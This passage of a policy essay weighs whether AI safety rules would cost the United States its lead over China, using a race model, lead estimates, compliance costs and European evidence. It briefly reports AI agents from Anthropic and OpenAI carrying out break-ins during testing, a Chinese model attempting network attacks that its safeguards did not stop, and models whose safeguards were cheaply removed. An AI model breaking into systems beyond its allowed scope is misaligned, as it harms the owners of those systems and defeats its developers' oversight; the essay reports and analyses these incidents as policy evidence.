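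Strategists who argue that China will not slow down point to its record. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) writes that Beijing accepts the benefits of the trade agreements it signs and uses state power to avoid the burdens. Critics reply that China is not running the race that Americans imagine. When people in Washington talk about the AI race, they usually mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches human abilities across most tasks. Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told the House select committee on China that Chinese policymakers and companies are running several AI races, including one for efficiency. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main national AI plan does not mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power,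 as a state-led attempt at AGI would require.

This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, and they spend less on it partly because they can't buy enough advanced chips. Beijing could also change its plans if it believed an American laboratory was close to building AGI. But the critics do establish that an American delay of a few weeks would not come during a Chinese sprint to build AGI. China also has rules of its own, which a later section describes.

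The most powerful advocate of the last premise is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles economic relations with China and helps run AI policy. In June 2026 he said that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported that he placed this above concerns about safety and jobs. By September he was saying that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, according to ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Commentators made the same case against Amodei's call for slower development, including Leavy in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

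Bessent's premise alone doesn't justify rejecting a rule, because a rule changes both the chance of an AI disaster and the chance of losing the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a testing requirement lowers the first by five percentage points and raises the second by one. The requirement would be worth having unless a Chinese lead were more than five times as bad as the disaster. Officials who call China the biggest risk rarely say how much a given rule would add to that risk.

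Amodei accepts most of the argument's premises but rejects its conclusion. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and writes that it would put Chinese projects "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes this passage and criticises it at length. But Amodei also thinks that American companies can slow down by as much as they are ahead, so he sees their lead as time they can use for safety as well as an advantage to protect.

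### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examines when competition leads developers to skimp on precautions. It works out how much safety a leader can maintain without losing its lead.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each losing team, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team does not care who wins if *e* = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if *e* = 1.

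Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by *D* (the paper writes this gap as ∆). To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the follower must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about *s* − *D*. If it holds back, the leader wins and the follower can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting therefore pays only if

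*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *es* > *D*.

So the leader can raise its safety to *s* = *D*/*e*, capped at 1, before the follower has any reason to overtake it. This limit rises with the size of the lead and falls as enmity grows.

Armstrong and colleagues did not study regulation, but it is easy to add to their formula. The following numbers illustrate this extension and are not estimates for America or China. Let the lead be *D* = 0.2 and enmity *e* = 0.5.

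| Safety rule | Winner | Chance that the winning system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.4 |
| Floor of 0.2 on the leader alone | Leader | 0.4 |
| Floor of 0.5 on the leader alone | Rival | Just under 0.3 |
| Floor of 0.5 on both | Leader | Just under 0.7 |

Without rules, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The follower's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it undercuts or holds back, so undercutting gains it nothing. If the leader's government then imposes a safety floor (a minimum level of precaution) of 0.5, the follower can win with a safety level just under 0.3. Its expected payoff is then just under 0.3, compared with 0.25 for holding back. The leader loses the race, and the world gets a more dangerous system than it would have had without the rule. This is the basic race argument, and it is correct within the model.

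The result reverses if the floor applies to both sides. The rival cannot go below 0.5, so the leader, with its advantage of 0.2, wins at any level below 0.7 and chooses the safest one it can. The leader is also secure under a floor that applies to it alone, as long as the floor is no larger than *D*, because even a rival that dropped every precaution could not get ahead of it.

In this example the leader would choose 0.4 without being told to, and with only two teams, a rule on the leader alone either changes nothing or makes it lose the race. But Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, points out that there are two barely controlled AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. If the example also includes a second American company, only 0.05 behind the leader, that company becomes the nearest competitor, and the leader can raise its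 safety level only to 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 without losing its lead. A national floor of 0.35 on the two American companies lets the leader go to just under 0.4, almost four times as high. The foreign rival, which no rule binds, still has no reason to undercut it, and the country keeps its lead.

A national rule can therefore be useful when companies at home are closer to one another than the foreign rival is to any of them. The rule stops them from using up the country's lead over China by competing with each other. It becomes dangerous when it requires more than *D*/*e*, so the size of the lead matters a great deal.

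Enmity also limits how safe the leader can be. At *e* = 1, the leader in the two-team example can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, half as high as before. This depends on the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to undercut the leader on safety. In this model, Bessent's language about a world with no day after tomorrow reduces American safety only if people in Beijing come to feel the same way about an American victory.

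The paper also finds, less intuitively, that more information can increase the danger. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is one in two if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to two in three if both teams know both capabilities, because teams that know they are closely matched cut their precautions most. Published rankings of AI models might therefore add to the pressure, though it is hard to imagine companies or governments doing without them.

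The model is too simple to settle the argument about AI policy, and its simplifications do not all favour the same side. It has a single finish line, after which the loser never catches up, so it exaggerates the harm of coming second if rivals can recover. It also subtracts every unit of safety from a team's speed, but a duty to publish a safety framework barely slows a developer, and some precautions make it faster. Commenters on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a system may have to be safe in some respects to be useful at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Capabilities in the model are also fixed, so it leaves out theft and the rules against theft that would protect *D*.

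Other simplifications make the model's results too favorable to rules. It excludes enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. The example also assumes that both teams obey the floor. The two governments would have to agree on such a floor and then check each other's laboratories, and neither has shown much willingness to do so.

### Abiri's case against deregulation

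Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, judges the race argument by its own aim of national security. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of dropping oversight to win the race. He finds three promises in it, all of which he considers false: a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security.

Abiri argues that a lasting lead is unlikely because AI spreads so quickly. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power and almost twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, open publication, leaks, and researchers who take their know-how to new jobs. He also thinks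 export controls pushed Chinese developers to do more with fewer chips. If a lead lasts for months, he writes, countries that give up oversight to get it accept permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

The figures are nearly two years old, and a popularity test among chatbot users is a poor measure of hacking skill or military value. His broader point has held up better, since nobody has yet shown how a country could lock in a lead. People who want to race reply that a lead America must renew every few months is still a lead, just as a navy stays ahead by building new ships. They also argue that AI that builds better AI could turn a small advantage into a large one. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this process was starting across the industry, including at Anthropic.

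If Amodei is right, the convergence of 2024 is a weak guide to the coming years. But he also warned that the same process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control AI systems. Skipping the tests would therefore be most dangerous in the months when a lead would be worth most.

Abiri counters the promise of faster innovation with cases in which regulation and speed went together. Britain's financial regulator let new firms test products under supervision, and authorised them 40% faster than usual. After a 1992 law gave the US drug regulator fees from companies and set it deadlines, the median review time for a new drug eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. Abiri concedes that bad rules can do real damage, and cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the financial crisis, raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

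These cases show that governments can regulate quickly, and that a regulator with money and deadlines is much better than one without. But they don't show that regulated industries move faster than unregulated ones, because Britain's firms and America's drug makers needed approval both before and after the reforms. One survey that he presents as early evidence from AI regulation asked investors about digital assets, which are mostly cryptocurrencies. The next section covers the direct evidence on what AI rules cost.

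His third target is the promise of greater security, on which the rest depends. In the near term, he expects deregulation to help foreign propagandists, since labels that record where an image came from, disclosure duties and liability all require laws. He fears that within a few years, unscreened models will help more people make biological weapons. In the long term, he fears that rivals who each believe they have no time for precautions will build systems that no state can control. His title describes how each country drops its safeguards to gain an advantage, leaving all of them less secure.

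Abiri also answers three arguments for racing to AGI. Some people say that democracies must get there first so that they can build in good values. He replies that being first does not help if others can copy the system and remove its safeguards, as researchers have done cheaply with Meta's Llama models. Others say that safety researchers need the newest models to experiment on. He thinks they lack understanding more than access, and points to the biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, agreed on containment rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975 and then resumed. Still others fear that everyone will benefit from the leader's safety discoveries but only the leader will lose time making them. In response, Abiri cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he says directed research into defence.

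The answer about chemical weapons is the weakest of the three because the Chemical Weapons Convention binds most of the world's states, including America's main rivals. In the race model, it is equivalent to a minimum safety standard for both sides, while the race argument objects to a standard that binds only one.

Abiri's first point is also in tension with his third. If AI abilities spread abroad within months, then an American rule that keeps weapons advice out of American models protects people only until anyone can download a foreign open-weight model that gives the same advice. Abiri could reply that a few months are worth having when defenders use them to repair software or screen DNA orders, and that rules on DNA orders work whichever model a criminal uses. This reply is good, but it supports some rules much better than others. The case for protecting model weights looks strong,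 because protection slows the spread itself. Rules on what a released model may tell its users look weaker unless other countries adopt them.

### Who promoted the race story

Abiri thinks the race argument persists partly because it suits companies that want fewer rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* goes further and argues that, since the mid-2010s, mainly people with an industry interest have used the idea of an arms race with China, and that they did so to resist regulation. A good deal of evidence supports this charge.

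American worry about Chinese AI took hold in 2017, when China's government set the goal of world leadership by 2030. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of users' data, he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. His notes for the hearing, which Abiri cites, included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

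The argument could also win funding. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that America would probably lose its leadership to China within a decade if it did not act, and asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Schmidt later founded a company that makes attack drones. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

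Once AI regulation became a serious prospect, the companies used the argument against it. Responsible Statecraft reports that Meta put more than $85 million into the American Edge Project, an advocacy group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation". The investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials in Washington begin conversations in favour of regulation but move to "we need to beat the Chinese" once he brings up China. In 2024 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

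By 2025, AI companies were using competition with China to justify a wide range of requests. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". His company had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its response. The publication Transformer found that OpenAI used the rivalry to justify every one of its proposals, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google cited the competition to argue for pre-emption, a federal law that would set aside state rules on frontier models.

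But the AI Now Institute's charge does not apply to everyone who uses the argument. Some of the officials behind Biden's 2022 export controls on chips came from research groups worried about catastrophic risks, and they wanted to keep China from getting powerful AI. Anthropic makes the same case for chip controls and also supports safety laws. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic refuses to sell to companies with majority Chinese ownership anywhere, so it must lose some business. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy and has close links with Anthropic.

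Defenders of the race argument counter that China is interfering in the American debate over AI. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI that people in China had used OpenAI's models for influence operations aimed at that debate. The finding may well be accurate, but OpenAI gains when the public distrusts opposition to data centres.

Neither charge bears on whether the premises are true. China may be close behind even if it suited Zuckerberg to say so, and a data centre may harm people living nearby even if a Chinese account complains about it. The history of lobbying matters more for claims that outsiders can't easily check. Companies know best what a safety test would cost them and how far ahead their unreleased models are. They have a motive to slant their answers to both questions, so officials need their own figures.

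### Whether a lead in models becomes lasting power

Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, disputes the premise that leadership brings decisive power. He accepts that America cannot stop while China continues, but he asks what America is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and vehicles. Even if a country's model scores well on tests, someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the finished drones to the battlefield.

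In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) compared the whole chain of industries behind AI. They found the advanced democracies dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and applications, and China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. They judged the two sides level in AI models. They warn against focusing on the sources of America's current lead, because China will draw on different strengths as the technology changes. If they are right, a safety rule that delayed America's frontier models by a month would affect only one part of this chain, and not the part where China's advantage is greatest.

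Critics of the race story disagree about how strong China is. In their review of the literature on an "AI cold war", He and Heeks report the criticism that the story exaggerates Chinese capabilities, while Goujon and colleagues find that Chinese and American models are level. Either view weakens the argument for racing. If China is far behind, America has room for more precautions. If the two are level, America has no lead in models to lose through safety rules, although it could still fall behind.

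Supporters of racing can answer that very capable AI would help supply the missing links by designing the drones and running the factories. Amodei's picture of a country of geniuses depends on this. So far, the clearest case of a model directly producing power is Mythos's hacking skill, which needed no factory. Bauschard himself grants that a Chinese system able to attack American infrastructure would give China a serious strategic advantage if no American system could stop it. The premise is much more convincing for a specific ability like this than for AI as a whole.

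He also points out that trying to get far ahead could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. He cites a 2025 report from the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were about to reach AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it still could. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this risk because its teams can only cut their precautions, whereas real states can also attack.

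Bauschard's best objection is that two of the premises conflict. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and armies, he asks, why should anyone assume that the United States will still control it? A more decisive lead would require more capable systems, which could do more damage if they acted against their operators. There is little reason to fear either a short delay or a loss of control if AI is an ordinary technology. Someone who fears a delay because they think AI will decide the fate of nations therefore also has reason to fear losing control of it, and cannot use the risk of delay to dismiss that danger.

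## What safety rules cost, and whether they explain Europe's lag

How much a safety rule matters to the race with China depends on how much it delays American developers and how far ahead they are. Researchers have measured the lead much more carefully than the delay. Even so, recent estimates of the lead range from a couple of weeks to about eight months, largely because researchers test different skills.

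### How far ahead American models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch combines the results of many tests into a single score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By December 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap was about eight months.

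A lead counted this way grows by one day every day and drops suddenly when a strong Chinese model comes out, so a single reading can mislead readers who don't know what came out just before it.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing office, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. To compare models, CAISI assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ). The function σ turns the difference into a probability, which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the test results, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

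DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The model nearly matched OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it solved 32% of CAISI's hacking problems, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5, and 46% of a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 79%. CAISI's estimate is the better of the two because a developer chooses which results to publish, whereas CAISI chose its tests in advance and kept some of them private so that nobody could train a model on the answers. However, the estimate comes from a government that wants to be ahead. The Decoder, an AI news site, suspected a political agenda and disputed CAISI's claim that the gap was widening, since independent measurements showed it to be roughly constant.

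In July, America's lead over China looked much shorter. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, presented Kimi K3, which finished ahead of Anthropic's flagship model from two months earlier in a popular ranking of text answers and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the six-to-12-month lead American officials had relied on might have collapsed. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks. The firm Artificial Analysis ranked only two models above Kimi K3, both very new.

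The gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models was wider on harder tests. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes asked the model to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying, so it is still a risk to badly defended companies.

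British testers also compared earlier open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. They found the two best Chinese models four to seven months behind in narrow cyber skills, compared with six to 10 months through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders (Clark, 2026). The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must work through many steps by itself. Epoch AI more recently compared open-weight and closed models across all skills and estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026. That is a rough guide to China's position, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

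Some published estimates give the gap in scores rather than months. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Converting this into time requires knowing how fast scores rise. The difference is larger than the 1.7% that Abiri cites for February 2025, so if the two figures are comparable, China stopped gaining on this measure.

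In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guesses that the model is at least four months behind, and most likely six. That estimate seems about right for the frontier as a whole. He adds that each month now contains more progress than it used to. A six-month lead is therefore worth more than it was in 2024, and each month of delay caused by a rule matters more too.

### What a review takes from the lead

The table compares the estimates above with the June order's 30-day review and the 90-day review in the draft that Trump rejected. In the table, a month is 30 days.

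| Estimate | Lead | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | 13% of the lead | 38% |
| Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 | 7 months | 14% | 43% |
| Mowshowitz on Kimi K3 | 6 months | 17% | 50% |
| Epoch AI on open-weight models in 2026 | 4 months | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek's own tests | 2 months | 50% | 150% |

If these figures are right, Trump had a reason to prefer the shorter period, because half of a six-month lead would be a lot to lose for a test. But the percentages apply in full only if the review delays training as well as release.

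If every new model must undergo a 30-day review but the developer can keep training the next one in the meantime, each release comes 30 days late and the delay does not grow. The delays add up if the developer cannot start on a new model until the review of the last one ends. With two generations a year, it would lose 60 days annually and use up a six-month lead in three years, assuming that its rival lost no time. A government that wants testing and also wants to keep the lead should therefore care more about whether research can continue during the review than about how long the review takes.

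The table also assumes that China's speed does not depend on America's. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, talent and data, and what it gets from America, for example through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). A company that learns from American models will also slow down if those models improve more slowly or come out later.

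Some evidence suggests that this dependence is large. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) quotes people familiar with the matter who said that Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Still, Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories publish real innovations. Delaying an American release by a month would probably delay China too, but by less than a month.

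### What compliance costs

Most safety rules take up a developer's money and staff time but don't delay its schedule. Estimates of these costs are scarce and rough. The most explicit one for laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act comes from Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year, and assumes a large company would spend $25 million to do similar work itself. By his calculation, that is about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expects GPT-6 to cost to train.

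People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, personnel and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a figure of 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for the two requirements likely to come next, outside audits and chips that report their location.

The cost of training is the least reliable figure here. If a developer trained a competitive model for $1 billion, the same $25 million of tests would add 2.5% to that cost. Revenue is a steadier basis for comparison. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, and $25 million is 0.2% of that. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the level at which California's fuller duties begin, it would be 5%.

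Alexander's figures can also be used to convert money into time. He equates America's tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, and estimates that a 2% increase in training costs would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 times. If the lead grows with the logarithm of the advantage, it would shrink by log₁₀(10/9.8), or about 0.9%, which is three to six days.

Alexander considers the possibility that his estimate is off by a factor of ten and that ten such rules follow one another. Ten increases of 10% each would multiply training costs by 2.6, which by the same formula would lose five to ten months, about the whole lead. It is therefore reasonable to oppose an inexpensive rule for fear of the rules that will follow it, although this argument depends on a prediction about politics. Chips matter far more than any rule now in force. Alexander warns that selling advanced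 chips to China could reduce the tenfold advantage to about twofold, which by this formula would lose eight to 17 months.

Europe has more estimates, but they concern a different part of the industry. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, put the cost of the EU's AI Act at €31 billion over five years. It drew on a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) had helped to write for the European Commission. CEPS objected that the calculation applied a worst case, a company with no quality controls, to far too much of the market. The Commission expected that making a €170,000 high-risk system meet the requirements would cost a company roughly €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4% of the system's value, plus several thousand euros for checking it.

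All these European figures concern the 2021 draft, which covered uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Legislators added the duties on general-purpose models later. The figures are useful for estimating costs to a hospital or a recruitment company, but almost no help in estimating costs to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What happened to French firms near 50 employees

The best-known measurement of how regulation affects innovation concerns French labour rules, not AI. Many of these rules begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including duties to set up a works council and share profits with staff, so a firm with 49 employees has a reason not to grow. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen asked whether the rules also discourage such firms from inventing things, since a successful invention tends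 to make a firm larger.

The economists combined administrative records of French firms with patent data. The share of firms that innovated rose with size but fell sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Because firms with 45 to 49 workers might have differed in some other way, the economists also looked at how firms reacted when demand grew in their export markets for reasons outside their control. Firms generally patented more, but the increase was much smaller among those just below the threshold.

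Aghion and his colleagues then fitted a model of the whole economy to these patterns. They concluded that the rules worked like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduced total innovation by 5% to 6%. Almost all of the loss was in incremental innovation. Firms near the threshold still pursued radical inventions, perhaps because a breakthrough would justify crossing it.

This is strong evidence that a rule can reduce innovation without forbidding any of it, and that the loss can be larger than the direct cost suggests. Innovation could therefore fall by more than Alexander's 1%. But the French rules affect a firm's decision whether to grow, and the leading AI developers passed every threshold long ago. None of them would shrink below $500 million in revenue to avoid publishing a safety framework. The effect is much more plausible for a start-up approaching the revenue threshold, or for one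 deciding whether to train a model slightly above the computing-power threshold.

The study also measured only how much the rules reduced innovation, and left out what French workers gained from them. A count of delayed AI models would likewise leave out any disasters that the delay prevented.

### Whether rules raise trust and adoption

Supporters of regulation, including Schumer in 2023, argue that it can help an industry. Abiri writes that clear rules reduce uncertainty, while unclear liability paralyses companies. He finds encouragement in environmental law, the subject of most of the research. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can prompt innovations that partly or fully offset the cost of compliance. A 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could stimulate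 cleaner technology.

In the last finding, environmental rules produced innovation only in the things they required. By analogy, AI safety rules should lead to better tests, better monitoring and better protection of model weights. These would be valuable but would not necessarily improve a country's best model.

The evidence on trust comes mostly from surveys. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought regulation was necessary. This shows that people want rules, but not that they use AI more once rules are in place. Trust and use were higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, where one would expect stronger institutions.

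Customers' behaviour gives the argument less support. Chan reports that Chinese models lag behind American ones in basic safety features, such as resistance to tricks that get around their safeguards. Yet Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Airbnb relies heavily on one for customer service. Developers choose them because they perform well at little or no cost, so safety does not decide the choice, at least for this group.

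Alexander's version of the argument is better because it does not depend on customers caring about safety in normal times. He writes that governments overreact after a catastrophe, as they did with aviation after 11 September 2001. A cheap rule that makes a first AI disaster less likely therefore also makes a panicked and much more expensive law less likely. Nobody can measure this benefit before a disaster, but the White House's reaction to Mythos, which had harmed nobody, was a mild example of such overreaction.

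### Europe as the warning example

Opponents of regulation can point to Europe, which has the strictest digital laws of any large democratic market and no company at the frontier of AI. According to Epoch, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Europe's best-known developer is Mistral, a French company. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored about the same on Epoch's index as a model Anthropic had released the previous October and already replaced.

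Some Europeans also argue that regulation holds Europe back. In his 2024 report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. In July 2025 the heads of several dozen European companies, including Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked the EU to suspend parts of the AI Act for two years.

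There is also direct evidence that one European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), did damage. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the privacy law, which took effect in May 2018, drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the arrival of new ones. They also found that some of the missing new apps would have succeeded, though some of the apps that disappeared were surely no loss.

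The most thorough reply to the charge is *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) by Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School. She accepts that Europe is behind but denies that its digital laws are the main reason. As part of her case, she points out that Google, Amazon and Facebook were giants before the GDPR existed, and that Europe failed to produce rivals while it regulated the internet lightly.

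Bradford gives four other explanations for Europe's lag. First, European start-ups have trouble raising money because the continent's capital markets are small and divided and its savers keep their wealth in banks. According to Draghi's report, funds in the EU raise 5% of the world's venture capital, and American funds 52%. Second, a European company that wants to grow must cope with many languages and national legal systems, while an American one starts with a single market of more than 300 million people. Third, bankruptcy law can leave a failed European founder in debt for years, whereas American law offers a quick new start, which makes people more willing to take risks. Fourth, the United States has attracted ambitious foreigners, many of whom founded its leading technology companies, while Europe loses many of its own scientists and entrepreneurs to the United States.

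The timing argument is even stronger for AI. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began a year later. By then OpenAI had been ahead of every European developer for years. Countries without such a law have not done better. Britain, which left the EU and never adopted the AI Act, has no independent company at the frontier, and neither does Japan, which chose light rules. Capital alone could explain much of Europe's lag. Chan reports that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on AI data centres. No European company could approach that amount.

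Bradford's argument gives weaker support to the claim that regulation has no economic cost. The GDPR findings suggest that regulation was one of several causes of Europe's lag. Her second explanation is also partly about regulation, because differing national rules help divide the European market. A founder in Lisbon may find a German employment law as much of an obstacle as an EU data law. But if Bradford is right about the main causes, repealing the AI Act would not give Europe a company like OpenAI, and adopting a similar law would not make California lag as Europe has.

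### What the EU has softened and what it now enforces

European officials have nonetheless moved towards the critics' position. In February 2025, in the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. That November it proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. Rules on uses such as recruitment and credit would wait until December 2027 at the latest, and rules on AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028. The Commission also wanted to extend some of the relief for small companies to medium-sized ones. It presented the package as a way to cut costs and make Europe more competitive.

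The proposed delay left the duties on frontier models in place. It was mainly for companies that use AI in sensitive work. Europe has far more of these than developers of frontier models, so the delay would ease the burden on European industry more than on OpenAI. This fits Alexander's view that a country loses more by burdening every school and business that uses AI than by burdening the few companies that build the largest models.

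Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The maximum fine for a company with OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue would be about $390 million. That is more than 15 times what Alexander allowed for a year of safety tests, so a developer that expected the Commission to find out would save nothing by skipping the tests.

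The first large cases may come soon. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after the break-ins by their AI agents. In October the Commission had reportedly asked the two companies how they test and contain their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents because it exempts research, according to another article in The Next Web. If the exemption holds, the Act will mostly affect what companies sell, and a dispute with Brussels can delay a European launch but not development in San Francisco. If the Commission can punish companies for what happens during a test, they will have to change how they develop models, which could slow them down everywhere. The Act would also address the danger more directly, since the break-ins happened during testing.

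### Whether rules protect the largest firms

Another objection is that heavy rules help the large companies they are supposed to restrain, because compliance has fixed costs that a large company can spread over more revenue. Alexander's figure of $25 million would be a tiny share of OpenAI's budget but could consume all of a start-up's.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), studied the outside companies that websites use for advertising, audience measurement and similar services. Just after the GDPR took effect, websites cut the number of these suppliers by 15%. They tended to drop the smaller ones, and concentration in this market rose by 17%, with Google gaining share. The law applied to small and large suppliers alike, but websites apparently felt safer with a company that could afford lawyers.

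Supporters of the American laws reply that they include an exemption the GDPR lacked. California's fuller duties apply only to developers that exceed the $500 million revenue threshold and also train very large models. A start-up below that threshold avoids most of the paperwork, so the law gives it a small advantage over OpenAI. This answers the objection for the laws now in force, but not for every proposal. A licensing system without a revenue threshold would strongly protect incumbents, because a newcomer would need government permission before it had any income to pay for the application.

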